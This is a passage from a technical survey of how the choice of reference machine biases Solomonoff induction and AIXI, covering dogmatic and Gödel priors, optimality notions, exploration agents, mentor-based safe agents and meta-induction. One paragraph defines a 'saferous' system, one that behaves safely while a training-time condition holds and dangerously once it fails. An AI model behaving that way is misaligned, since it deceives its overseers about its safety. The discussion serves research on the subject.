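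The same prior hardly harms a predictor. If we rescale the two weights to sum to one, the original mixture has a weight of 1/11, so on any data the predictor loses at most $\log_2 11$, about 3.5 bits, more than the original mixture would.

Leike and Hutter also apply the construction to an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 otherwise. If $\pi$ gets every third bit right, it earns 1/3 on average, which is above the threshold. A dogmatic AIXI then gets only a third of the bits right, fewer than random guessing would.

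This method can impose even a policy that earns very little, if the agent discounts the future. With discount factors of $0.99^t$, everything after the first 459 steps counts for less than 1% of the total. There are only finitely many histories of that length, and $\pi$ has some positive expected value after each of them, so we can set $\varepsilon$ below the smallest of these values. AIXI then copies $\pi$ for 459 steps, and the values of AIXI and $\pi$ differ by less than 0.01 in every environment. If the agent has a finite lifetime, then for every policy, computable or not, there is a universal prior that makes AIXI follow that policy exactly for its entire lifetime.

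### The Gödel prior

Hutter proposed AIXItl as a computable approximation to AIXI, with limits on running time and program length. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike showed another way that the choice of machine can disable this agent.

AIXItl considers programs that output both an action and an estimate of the reward their policy will earn. It first searches through all proofs up to a certain length in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and keeps the programs it can prove never overestimate their reward. At each step it runs these programs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

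Let $q$ be a program that lists the consequences of Peano arithmetic and halts if it finds a contradiction. Leike defines a machine that, at the agent's time step $k$, first runs $q$ for $k$ steps. If $q$ halts, the machine outputs an impossible value, which would invalidate every program's guarantees. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the ordinary machine $U$.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then $q$ never halts and the two machines always give the same output. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that $q$ never halts. Any proof that some program's promises are sound would also prove that $q$ never halts, so no such proof exists. AIXItl therefore never verifies a program, however much time it has, and never acts.

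This failure comes from the way the bad machine is described, which affects what AIXItl can prove. It does not come from the weights, since the bad machine gives every string of data the same probability as the good one. Leike considers AIXItl needlessly complicated and points out that a program can approximate a nearly optimal AIXI through guesses that eventually settle, without searching for proofs. That would avoid the Gödel prior, but not the dogmatic prior.

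### How far apart the machines are

All three bad machines are universal, so the invariance theorem applies to them. Leike gives upper bounds on the lengths of the compilers in both directions. In the table, $K(\cdot)$ is Kolmogorov complexity on the ordinary machine $U$, and the bounds in the middle column omit a fixed constant.

| Prior | Extra bits to run the bad machine on $U$ | Extra bits to run $U$ on the bad machine |
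|---|---|---|
| Indifference | $K(U)+K(m)$ | $m$ |
| Dogmatic | $K(U)+K(\pi)+K(\varepsilon)$ | $\lceil\log_2(1/\varepsilon)\rceil$ |
| Gödel | $K(U)+K(\text{Peano arithmetic})$ | 0 |

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the dogmatic machine needs 4 extra bits to run any of $U$'s programs, and with $\varepsilon=0.001$ it needs 10. The compiler that lets $U$ run the dogmatic machine's programs must include a description of $\pi$, but this is short if $\pi$ is a simple policy like "always press left". A predictor that switched to a machine with a 4-bit compiler would lose at most 4 more bits in total. An agent making the same switch could lose almost nine tenths of the available reward at every step, so requiring short compilers would not by itself exclude dogmatic machines.

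### Is AIXI still optimal?

In 2005, Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. The bad priors cast doubt on this, because most known optimality results either depend on the choice of universal Turing machine or hold for every policy.

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to measure an agent's intelligence by how well it achieves goals across a wide range of environments. Formally, the *Legg-Hutter intelligence* of a policy is its value in each environment, averaged with the prior weights:

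$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi=V_\xi^\pi.$$

AIXI maximises the right-hand side by definition, so it has the highest possible score. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents AIXI as the upper bound of this measure, which is correct if the agent and the measure use the same universal prior.

AIXI can score close to the minimum if its prior differs from the one used to score it. The lowest-scoring policy minimises expected reward under $\xi$. A computable policy can score as close to this minimum as we like by copying that policy's actions from a table for enough steps, and a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow the computable policy. Leike and Hutter summarise the result as "Some AIXIs are Stupid".

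The measure can also use a prior chosen to give a particular AIXI a low score. For example, the prior could give a weight of 0.99 to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99. Any computable policy, including "do nothing", can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the universal prior is chosen to suit it.

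*Pareto optimality* does not depend on the weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has it. If policy B does better than policy A in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. We can build an environment that reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes A's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. B does worse than A there, so B doesn't dominate A. This environment needs only finitely many internal states, so the result also holds for classes far smaller than the set of all computable environments.

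Leike concludes that *asymptotic optimality* is the only remaining standard that is objective and non-trivial. An agent meets it if, in every environment in the class, its value converges to the best value achievable from its current position. The strong form requires this convergence with probability one. The weak form requires only that the average shortfall over time converge to zero, so an agent may keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough. A third form requires the expected shortfall to converge to zero.

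AIXI also fails this test, and not only under specially built priors. Laurent Orseau proved that if the class contains all computable environments, no choice of positive weights makes the Bayes-optimal agent asymptotically optimal. Leike's version of the proof uses an environment where one action always gives a reward of 0.5 and the other starts a detour with no reward. The detours get longer, so that each one takes up nearly all of the future that has significant weight under the agent's discounting.

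Suppose the agent kept taking detours forever. On-policy convergence implies that its expected value at the start of a detour would approach zero. But the posterior probability of the true environment never falls below its prior weight $w$, so the agent could always expect at least $0.5w$ from staying. It must therefore stop taking detours at some point. Another environment might be identical up to that point and then start giving a reward of 1 for the action the agent has given up. The agent would never find out, and would receive 0.5 less reward than the optimum at every later step. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

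### Where a bad prior loses its hold

A dogmatic prior does not trap the agent in every task. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if it cares only about the next reward. Given the policy that gets every third bit right, an agent with a long horizon obeys because it expects an average reward of 1/3, but an agent with a one-step horizon learns that obeying will earn almost nothing at two steps out of three. It loses almost nothing by departing from the policy at one of those steps, and its first correct guess refutes the hell hypothesis.

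But this escape depends on the task. In the two-button example, obeying gives an immediate reward of 0.2 at every step, which is more than 0.091, so even a one-step agent would keep pressing the left button.

A more general exception concerns Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Such a process is *ergodic* if the agent can always reach any state from any other, so that no mistake is permanent. Hutter proved that a Bayes-optimal agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all ergodic processes with finitely many states if its *effective horizon* grows without limit. The effective horizon is the number of steps after which the remaining rewards count for less than some small fraction of the total. As it grows, the steps spent exploring the whole process account for a vanishing share of that total.

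Leike qualifies this exception in two ways. A dogmatic prior can still trap the agent if the horizon stays bounded, as it does with discount factors of $0.99^t$. The mixture must also contain only ergodic processes, which gives the hell hypothesis zero weight; an ergodic true environment is not enough. The exception therefore doesn't apply to a universal agent, whose hypothesis class contains every computable hell. Any other Bayesian agent whose class includes irreversible penalties is also vulnerable to dogmatic priors.

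### Adding exploration

AIXI stops testing its beliefs too soon, so the obvious remedy is to make it explore more than is optimal under its prior. Leike argues that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore infinitely often, for a whole effective horizon each time. An environment can open a new path at any step, and the agent can't find out where a long path leads by exploring it only briefly.

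An agent using *Thompson sampling* draws an environment at random from its posterior, follows that environment's best policy for an effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike proved that the agent's expected shortfall goes to zero over time in any countable class that contains the true environment.

Thompson sampling can undo a dogmatic prior. Suppose the agent in the example has only two hypotheses: the right button leads to hell, with probability 10/11, or it pays 1, with probability 1/11. A Bayes-optimal agent never presses the right button. A Thompson sampler draws the second hypothesis after 11 draws on average, presses the button, and learns the truth. The prior still determines how long this takes. If the threshold were 0.001, the average wait would be 1,001 draws. The wait can be even longer for a universal class, which contains the mixture $\xi$ as a hypothesis. If $\xi$ has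 a weight close to one, a Thompson sampler will act like AIXI most of the time.

Thompson sampling also gives up reward that a Bayesian agent with a good prior would earn. Leike describes a row of levers in which the first gives a reward slightly below 1, one unknown lever gives 1, and the rest give 0. If there are 100 candidates for the best lever and the first lever gives 0.999, then over 100 steps an agent that always pulls the first lever falls 0.1 short of the best possible total, while a Thompson sampler falls about 50 short.

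Other agents explore to learn. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp switches to exploring whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon grows more slowly than time. Optimistic agents instead act on the most favourable hypothesis they have not ruled out. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) states that optimism gives weak asymptotic optimality only in a restricted set of environments.

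Leike and Hutter listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible in 2015, but the theorem they cited covers only deterministic policies. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presented an agent called Inq, which explores at random, with a higher probability when it expects to learn more. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments if its horizon is bounded. The paper left open whether any agent can achieve this with an unbounded horizon.

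*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that meets nearly the same standard with a much simpler rule. AIQI predicts its own future rewards directly instead of modelling the environment. At each step it acts at random with a small fixed probability, and otherwise takes the action with the highest predicted return. With probability one, its shortfall eventually stays within any tolerance chosen in advance. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the proof requires the probability of a random action to be at most 1 in 10,000. No deterministic policy, including AIXI, can guarantee a tolerance below 1/4.

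The random actions must never die out. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ may miss features of the environment that appear at ever longer intervals. The proof for AIQI also assumes that the agent's hypothesis class contains the true distribution of its returns. This is a demanding condition because the returns depend on the agent's own behaviour.

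These guarantees remove the prior's influence only in the limit. As Leike notes, an asymptotically optimal agent may behave in any way for any finite number of steps, even though discounting makes early rewards count the most.

### The price of exploration

Exploration corrects a false belief in hell, but it also leads the agent into any hell that exists. If the right button in the example did bring a permanent reward of 0, the dogmatic agent would be right to keep pressing the left one, while the Thompson sampler would press the right one after 11 draws on average.

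No policy avoids this problem in every environment. Hutter describes two environments, each with actions A and B. In one, starting with A leads to a reward of 1 forever and starting with B leads to 0 forever, while in the other the rewards are swapped. Whichever action an agent takes first, it loses one unit of reward per step forever in one of the two environments. Leike shows that the losses can be kept small if the environment is recoverable, meaning that the effect of earlier mistakes fades once the agent switches to the best policy. In such an environment, and under mild conditions on discounting, an agent whose expected shortfall vanishes also has vanishing average regret, measured in rewards.

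Asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid traps. It compares the agent's value with the best value achievable from its current position, and in a trap all actions are equally bad. An agent caught in a trap therefore counts as optimal. Leike, using a formulation suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord, writes that an agent in an environment with traps either gets caught in one or is not asymptotically optimal.

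Cohen and colleagues turned this into a theorem. They assume that the true environment offers no way to secure nearly maximal rewards forever. For a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, every conceivable event then either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability one. This is because the agent can't rule out that some untried course of action leads to a higher reward, so it has to keep trying everything. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that couldn't bring about its own destruction would have lost many of its normal abilities.

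One response is to plan for the worst case instead of the average. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that can hold a set of hypotheses without assigning weights to them and chooses the action with the best guaranteed value. In simple repeated choices where the agent had no basis for assigning probabilities, it had lower worst-case regret than standard learners. This approach avoids having to weight the hypotheses within the set, but it makes the choice of the set more important. If the set contained every computable environment, each action would lead to hell in at least one of them. Every policy would then have a guaranteed value of zero, so the agent would have no basis for choosing between policies, as under the indifference prior.

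Another response is to let someone else explore. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, note that an agent in a fully general environment can't guarantee its safety on its own, and that AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or heads into them. Their agent has access to one or more trusted mentors. Its prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is large, though the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of ordinary rewards, the agent avoids anything new that might bring $-L$. A dogmatic prior deters exploration in a similar way, but here the designers intend the effect and rely on the mentors to explore.

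The agent hands control to a mentor whenever the best value it can expect is $-1$ or lower. If $L$ is 100, for example, this happens when every action carries a 2% chance of $-100$ forever, since the expected value is then at most $-1.02$. The agent also hands over control at random times, less and less often, to learn from what the mentors do.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all steps, and that it never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has done so. The performance bound depends on the true environment's prior weight $w$ only through $\ln(1/w)$, much as a predictor's regret bound does. But the bound compares the agent with its mentors, not with the best possible policy, and the agent needs their help for a long time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the schedule in the proof has mentors in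 control about 70% of the time around step one million, and about 4% around step one trillion.

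## Conditions proposed for choosing a natural reference machine

The machines behind the indifference, dogmatic and Gödel priors all look contrived. Leike and Hutter wrote that any search for a natural machine should count the indifference and dogmatic machines as unnatural, and Leike later added the Gödel machine. But all three are universal, so excluding them requires a further condition. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, called the formal identification of natural universal machines "the most important open, but unfortunately likely also the hardest, problem" in universal induction. He described a moderate version of the problem, which is to list properties that a good machine should have and show that at least one machine has them all, and a grand version, which is to find the single best machine.

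We can judge a proposed condition partly by whether it excludes the known bad machines, whether it leaves one machine or at least a family of machines that mostly agree, and whether it gives any reason to expect true predictions.

### A random walk through the machines

Hutter's example of the grand version was the work of the physicist Markus Müller. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) starts from the idea that contrived machines are hard to emulate. For instance, an ordinary machine needs a compiler of about a million bits to emulate the earlier machine with a million-bit string built in, but that machine needs only one extra bit to run the ordinary machine's programs.

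Müller used this asymmetry to define a random walk. Feeding a universal machine $U$ the bit 0 gives, in effect, a new machine whose output on a program $p$ is $U$'s output on $0p$. Feeding it a 1 gives another machine, and at least one of the two is universal. The walk moves to the universal one, or to either with equal probability if both are. Since every universal machine has a program that emulates any other, the walk can get from any universal machine to any other.

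A *stationary distribution* is an assignment of probabilities to the machines that a step of the walk leaves unchanged. Suppose there were only two machines, and the walk went from the ordinary one to the contrived one with probability 1/1,024 and back with probability 1/2. The traffic in the two directions balances when the contrived machine has probability 1/513 and the ordinary one 512/513. With such probabilities $\mu(U)$ for all universal machines, we could average their priors,

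$$P(x)=\sum_U \mu(U)\,P_U(x),$$

and define the complexity of $x$ as $-\log_2 P(x)$. Nobody would have to choose a machine, and it wouldn't matter where the walk began.

Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists. The proof builds an endless sequence of machines $M_1, M_2, M_3,\ldots$ The machine $M_i$ reads $i$ bits. If they are all zeros, it behaves like an ordinary universal machine from then on, and otherwise it turns into $M_{i+1}$. Every machine in the sequence is universal, because a run of zeros gives access to the ordinary one. But the walk moves on from $M_i$ to $M_{i+1}$ with probability $1-2^{-i}$, so the chance that it follows the sequence forever is

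$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac34\times\tfrac78\times\cdots\approx 0.289.$$

A walk that starts at $M_1$ therefore has at least a 29% chance of never returning. Because the walk can get from any machine to any other, its long-run share of time at each machine is zero, so these shares cannot form a probability distribution. Müller compares the sequence to a computer virus, since each machine emulates many slightly modified copies of itself.

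On LessWrong, a commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* similarly suggested measuring the distance between two languages by the length of an interpreter. Another reader replied that this resembled finding a stationary distribution but couldn't tell whether one existed, and none exists for Müller's version of the walk.

Müller gives a second proof, which explains more. Any computable rule that renames strings one for one, such as flipping every bit, can be applied to everything a machine prints. The result is another machine, and the walk among the renamed machines has the same probabilities as before. In a stationary distribution, each string would therefore have the same probability as its renamed version. But renamings can turn any string into infinitely many others, and infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to one. The even spread over an infinite list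 of hypotheses failed for the same reason.

Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every machine resets to one fixed machine whenever a chosen word appears in its input. If the word is three bits long, the walk has at least a 1/8 chance of a reset in any three steps, so it keeps returning to the fixed machine. But someone has to choose the word and the fixed machine. Renaming the outputs of the whole set also gives a different set with an equally good stationary distribution, so no set can be uniquely natural.

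Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. To ask how complex the state of a box of gas is, for instance, we must first write the state as a string, and we could list the particles' positions before or after their velocities. This conclusion is broader than the theorem, which covers only the random walk. The argument is strongest against methods based only on how machines emulate one another, because renaming strings leaves that unchanged. For example, flipping every bit after the hundredth turns "1 forever" into "1 for 100 steps, then 0 forever", so a method unaffected by renaming cannot favor agent A's language over agent B's.

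### Short compilers in both directions

In 2005, Hutter suggested a simpler condition based on the compiler constant, that the chosen machine should have a short compiler on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter consider also requiring a short compiler for the reference machine on the chosen one. Short compilers keep each hypothesis's weight similar on the two machines, which limits how much anyone can bias the prior by giving a strange environment a very short program.

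Given the compiler lengths of the bad machines, the reverse requirement excludes the indifference machine if the agent's lifetime is long. However, a dogmatic machine with a simple policy can meet both requirements, and a limit on compiler length tight enough to exclude it would probably also exclude most practical programming languages.

The condition also presupposes a reference machine. The compiler constant between languages A and B is at least 15 bits, so with a limit of 10 bits, someone who starts from A has to reject B, and vice versa. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the condition only pushes the choice back to the reference machine. If we used a third machine to justify the reference machine, we would have to justify the third machine too.

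We can't stop this regress by replacing the single machine with a unique group of machines that all have short compilers for one another, because Müller's renamings can turn one such group into another. If we flip every bit after the hundredth in the outputs of a whole group, the compilers between its members keep exactly the same lengths. The group around language A then becomes a group of languages with equally short compilers, in which "1 for 100 steps, then 0" has the 5-bit program and "1 forever" has the 20-bit one, as in language B.

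### The smallest machine

Contrived machines often contain something extra, such as a built-in string or a policy, so another proposal is to use the smallest universal machine. One candidate is John Tromp's binary lambda calculus, a language in which every program is a function written as a string of bits. An interpreter for the language can be written in the language itself in little more than 200 bits, about the size of 25 characters of text at 8 bits each.

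But such a figure measures the interpreter's length in its own language. Another minimal language builds all its programs by combining two basic functions. A simple code for it uses two bits for each basic function and one bit for each application of one function to another. The table compares the lengths of three small programs in the two languages.

| What the program does | Binary lambda calculus | Two basic functions |
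|---|---|---|
| Returns its input | 4 bits | 8 bits |
| Takes two inputs and returns the first | 7 bits | 2 bits |
| Takes $f$, $g$ and $x$, and applies $f(x)$ to $g(x)$ | 23 bits | 2 bits |

Both languages are tiny, but the shortest program in one is the longest in the other. *Universal Induction with Varying Sets of Combinators* (2013), which studies languages of the second kind, argues that the choice of machine matters even for induction over very simple hypotheses, where one might hope any unbiased machine would work. It adds that researchers usually choose the details of a language with only very loose justification.

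Counting the parts of a Turing machine does not give a neutral measure of its size. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that Kolmogorov complexity depends only on what a universal machine does, not on how it is built. Since a universal machine simulates other machines, two universal machines that use the same code for those machines must give the same outputs. Choosing a universal machine is therefore equivalent to choosing a code, and they think it is easier to argue that a code is natural. This makes the question more concrete, but they agree that it does not solve the problem.

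*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the universe as the reference machine. The complexity of a message is then the volume of the smallest machine that can compute it. The laws of physics determine which machines are possible, so this measure depends less on convention than a count of bits does. But a learner would have to know those laws before it could work out its prior, and the laws are among the things it's supposed to learn.

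If we could agree on a measure of size, choosing the smallest machine would probably exclude the dogmatic machine, which is an ordinary machine with a policy added. It might also leave just one machine. Ebtekar and colleagues make the less demanding suggestion of treating a minimal machine as a "Schelling point", an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Each person would supply their background knowledge as a separate input. Agreeing on a machine would make different people's results comparable and keep the constants in the theorems small, but it would not show that hypotheses with short programs on that machine are more likely to be true.

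### A random policy that scores one half

Shane Legg and Joel Veness placed a condition on the prior as a whole. They made it symmetric, so that a policy choosing actions at random has a Legg-Hutter intelligence of exactly 1/2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leike and Hutter call this condition natural, but it does not exclude dogmatic priors.

One way to meet the condition is to pair every environment with another of equal weight that gives reward $1-r$ wherever the original gives $r$. A random policy ignores its rewards, so it loses in one environment exactly what it gains in the other. A policy that responds to its rewards can learn which of the two environments it is in and do better.

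A prior can also reach the right score without such twins. Suppose a random policy scores only 0.1 under some dogmatic prior, because it soon departs from the required policy and gets a permanent reward of 0. We can mix in an environment that pays 1 at every step whatever the agent does, with a weight of 4/9. The random policy then scores

$$\tfrac59\times 0.1+\tfrac49\times 1=0.5.$$

The new environment pays the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. AIXI is exactly as dogmatic as before.

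Requiring the twins themselves would be stricter, and would weaken the dogmatic prior without removing it. Under the twin of the hell hypothesis, an agent that disobeys receives a reward of 1 forever. Suppose the agent in the two-button example has learned the left button's reward and still considers the hell hypothesis and its twin equally probable. With a threshold of 0.1, pressing the right button has an expected value of at most $0.909\times 0.5+0.091$, or about 0.55. If the left button gives 0.2, the agent will try the right one if its expected value is near that limit. If the left button gives 0.6, the agent presses it forever, even if the right one would give 1.

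Too much symmetry also makes learning impossible, so a prior that rewards learning has to favor some environments over others. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) considers environments with a fixed, finite number of internal states that never return to a state they have left. If all these environments have equal weight, every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. This is because for each environment in which an action brings one reward, there is an equally weighted environment that differs only in the reward for that action. The past then carries no information about the future, as in the earlier example of an even spread over functions.

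### Averaging over all the machines

If no single machine stands out, it may seem fairer to use them all. In August 2026, Young published a model that does this, called hierarchical Solomonoff induction. It has a *hyperprior*, which gives a weight $\mathcal H(U)$ to each universal machine $U$. The prior probability of a string is the average of the machines' priors:

$$P_{\mathcal H}(x)=\sum_U\mathcal H(U)\,P_U(x).$$

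The model is meant for learning from a set of separate sequences, such as the documents used to train a language model. After each sequence, it multiplies every machine's weight by the probability that machine assigned to the sequence. This way it can learn which language suits the data, which it may not be able to do in time from a single stream.

Suppose the hyperprior splits its weight equally between languages A and B, and again ignore all but the two hypotheses about the stream of ones. The first sequence consists of 101 ones. Language A gives it a probability of about $2^{-5}$ and language B about $2^{-20}$, so the odds on A rise from even to 32,768 to 1. When a second sequence starts with a hundred ones, the model predicts another 1 with a probability of about 0.9999. If the model had started with a weight of only $2^{-30}$ on A, it would have needed two sequences of 101 ones to reach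 even odds, and a third to reach 32,768 to 1.

Young proves a regret bound for this kind of learning. If one machine $U$ generates all the sequences independently, the model's total log loss exceeds that of $U$ by at most $\log_2(1/\mathcal H(U))$ bits, however many sequences there are. This bound has the same form as the one for an ordinary mixture, with the hyperprior in place of the prior. Young accepts that the model depends on its hyperprior just as Solomonoff induction depends on its machine.

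For individual strings, averaging over machines yields the same set of priors as using single machines. Half of Young's proof shows that an average of universal mixtures is itself a universal mixture, since we can multiply the weights and add them up. The other half, applied to agent B's prior, goes as follows.

1. Take any average $c$ over all the machines, with positive weights that a program can approximate from below. A program can approximate $c$ in the same way, so $c$ is one of the hypotheses in B's prior and already has some positive weight there.
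2. Remove a small part $\delta$ of that weight. Scaled back up, the rest of B's prior is still a universal prior, so it belongs to some machine $V$.
3. Give $V$ a weight of $1-\delta$, and spread the remaining $\delta$ over all the machines in the proportions that $c$ uses. This average is exactly B's prior.

So an agent that averages over every machine may still predict a 0 after a hundred ones. The same result holds if the hyperprior also includes machines that are not universal. Young calls this a partial answer to Hutter's open problem, because if some class of machines has properties that make it better for induction, that class can't allow arbitrary weights on the machines. Young's theorem does not show how to restrict the weights.

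### Principles of rational behaviour

In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) tried to derive the prior from four principles that constrain how an agent behaves.

- *Computability*: to predict a sequence, the agent chooses a program for the reference machine that outputs the prediction.
- *Rationality*: its choices between bets are consistent. If it accepts two bets, for example, it also accepts their sum, and it never refuses a certain gain.
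- *Indifference*: its initial choice between programs depends only on their lengths and on what is at stake.
- *Time consistency*: new data don't change its choice of program if they agree with the program's output and the stakes remain the same.

By a theorem about separating acceptable bets from unacceptable ones, a rational agent acts as if it had probabilities. Computability means these probabilities are assigned to programs, indifference sets their starting values at 2^(−program length), and time consistency leads to Bayesian updating. Together, these four assumptions give Solomonoff induction, and Sunehag and Hutter show that dropping any one of them leaves the procedure incompletely specified.

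However, the set-up already includes a reference machine. Sunehag and Hutter illustrate its influence with a box that contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. Suppose a code first separates fruit from vegetables and then apples from oranges. Indifference at each step gives the carrot a probability of 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. If the code instead has one letter for each object, each has a probability of 1/3. To limit this freedom, they require the code to be a universal machine, so that no other computable code gives an object more than a constant times the weight the universal machine gives it. But the dogmatic machine is also universal, and an agent that uses it can satisfy all four principles.

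Another approach keeps every universal machine and gives up the predictions that differ between them. *Realism about the external world* (2026) takes this approach to a theory that uses algorithmic probability, on the grounds that theorems in the field hold for every universal machine. For example, on every such machine, the probability that the next bit is a 1 approaches one as a run of ones grows without limit. This removes the need to choose a machine, but the theory then makes no prediction about the next bit after any particular number of ones. Agents A and B both satisfy the limit and still disagree about bit 101. An agent that has to act would often get no recommendation, since any policy is nearly optimal under some universal machine.

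### Languages that suit the world

Before Leike and Hutter's work on bad priors, Hibbard had shown that a suitable choice of machine lets a single environment determine agents' Legg-Hutter scores almost entirely. To prevent this, Hibbard proposes writing environments in an ordinary programming language and setting a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum keeps a few very short programs from dominating. The maximum leaves only finitely many environments, so their weights no longer have to shrink as they become more complex. The weights could even grow, which Hibbard considers reasonable for a test of intelligence because longer programs can pose harder problems. But the maximum also means the prior is no longer universal, since it gives zero weight to any environment that needs a longer program. Hibbard also doesn't define "ordinary" mathematically, and the word describes what programmers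 happen to use.

Hibbard proposes that actions and observations be numbers and that the programming language include arithmetic. Short programs will then often respond to similar actions in similar ways, so an agent can learn from cases that resemble the present one and should make better predictions. Hibbard argues that this favours environments that resemble the physical world, which people describe largely with numerical variables. This argument depends on what we already know about the world.

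Sterkenburg raises a general objection to such searches for a natural machine. The theory's main guarantee, convergence for every computable source, holds equally for all universal machines, so an argument for choosing one of them must rest on something else. Such arguments, he writes, "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases", meaning the assumptions a learner brings to the data. In his view, researchers would do better to work out which assumptions their learning methods rely on and when those assumptions are appropriate.

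According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, Solomonoff found an objective universal device but rejected it because it contained no prior information. He had come to see subjectivity as a desirable and necessary feature of algorithmic probability.

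## Accepting a prior that is relative to background knowledge

Solomonoff later held that a prior should contain what its user already knows. This suggests giving up the search for a neutral language. Every prior would then depend on what a particular learner knows, and we would have to ask which guarantees it can still have. Ebtekar and colleagues published the most developed version of this idea in September 2026. They begin by proving that experience alone can't supply a prior.

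### Why past success doesn't settle it

In their example of a function on the numbers 0 to 18 that maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves, most people guess $f_1(x)=x$. But consider

$$f_2(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11),$$

where we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19. The product is zero at the three observed points, so $f_2$ fits the data equally well, and it maps 0 to 9.

The size of a hypothesis class gives no reason to dismiss $f_2$ as tailored to the data. Statisticians guard against tailoring by choosing a small class, since a small class is unlikely to contain a function that fits by luck. But $f_1$ and $f_2$ each belong to a class of 361 functions, $f_1$ to those of the form $a_1x+a_0$ and $f_2$ to those of the form $x^3-4x^2+a_1x+a_0$. Whichever of the two functions is true, the class containing it does well and the other does badly. A general preference for low powers of $x$ doesn't work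 either, because it does very badly on the simple function that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that we can't escape the problem by appealing to the past success of straight lines, because learning from past problems is itself a learning problem. There are $19^{19}$ functions on the 19 points, and we can give each a serial number. A sequence of learning problems is then also a function, from problem numbers to serial numbers. Suppose a learner has seen the complete solutions to the first thousand problems, and all were straight lines. Equal numbers of the possible sequences that start this way continue with each of the $19^{19}$ functions. If all sequences are equally probable, the thousand straight lines therefore carry no information about the next problem.

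Evolution does not solve the problem of priors. Suppose each creature in a population computes one function, and all functions are equally common. Each day the creatures face one number, and only those that return it unchanged survive. After days with 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three correctly. But when a new number arrives on the fourth day, only one in nineteen survives, the same fraction as on the first day. Selection acts on this population exactly as Bayes' rule acts on a prior, so the survivors do no better than chance on untested inputs. Real evolution probably began with an uneven population, since molecules form simple computing mechanisms more readily than complicated ones.

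The same ambiguity affects AI training. Ebtekar and colleagues define "saferous" as "safe while $E$ holds, dangerous otherwise", where $E$ is a condition that holds throughout training but fails in use. Every safe response in training is also saferous, so the training data alone don't determine whether the system has learned to be safe or saferous.

Critics have attacked the uniform prior behind the counting arguments. Schurz (2023), in *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, objects that David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem rests on one particular prior that is hostile to induction. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, had objected that under a uniform prior, even after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow is as likely as a blue one. They used Solomonoff's prior instead and proved what they call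 an "extremely weak" result, that some algorithm then does better than guessing, on average, when it has seen the labels of all but a fixed number of a large set of examples.

The critics are right that nobody has to accept an even spread, but rejecting it doesn't settle which uneven prior to use. Choosing the one that has worked so far is justified only if one's prior already makes past successes likely to continue. Lattimore and Hutter described Solomonoff's bias as favouring no class of structured problems over any other, which is hard to reconcile with agent B's preference for a switch at step 101.

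### Accessible methods

Ebtekar and colleagues base their proposed way forward on Schurz's work on David Hume's problem of induction. Hume showed that we can't justify induction by its past success without already relying on induction, as Sterkenburg explains in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*. In *Meta-Induction*, Schurz (2020) accepts this and aims for something weaker. He tries to show that a certain method is optimal in every possible world among the methods *accessible* to the person predicting. This method bases its forecasts on the track records of all the accessible methods. In a world hostile to induction, it may only be "best of a bad lot". *Identification and indetermination in the meta inductive approach to induction* traces the aim of proving optimality rather than reliability to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach.

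A method can be accessible because it is simple, such as "always predict 1", or because it is established and available, such as a standard software package. A method that contains next year's sports results is inaccessible this year. It would predict better than any method we have, but its theoretical existence is no reason to change how we predict.

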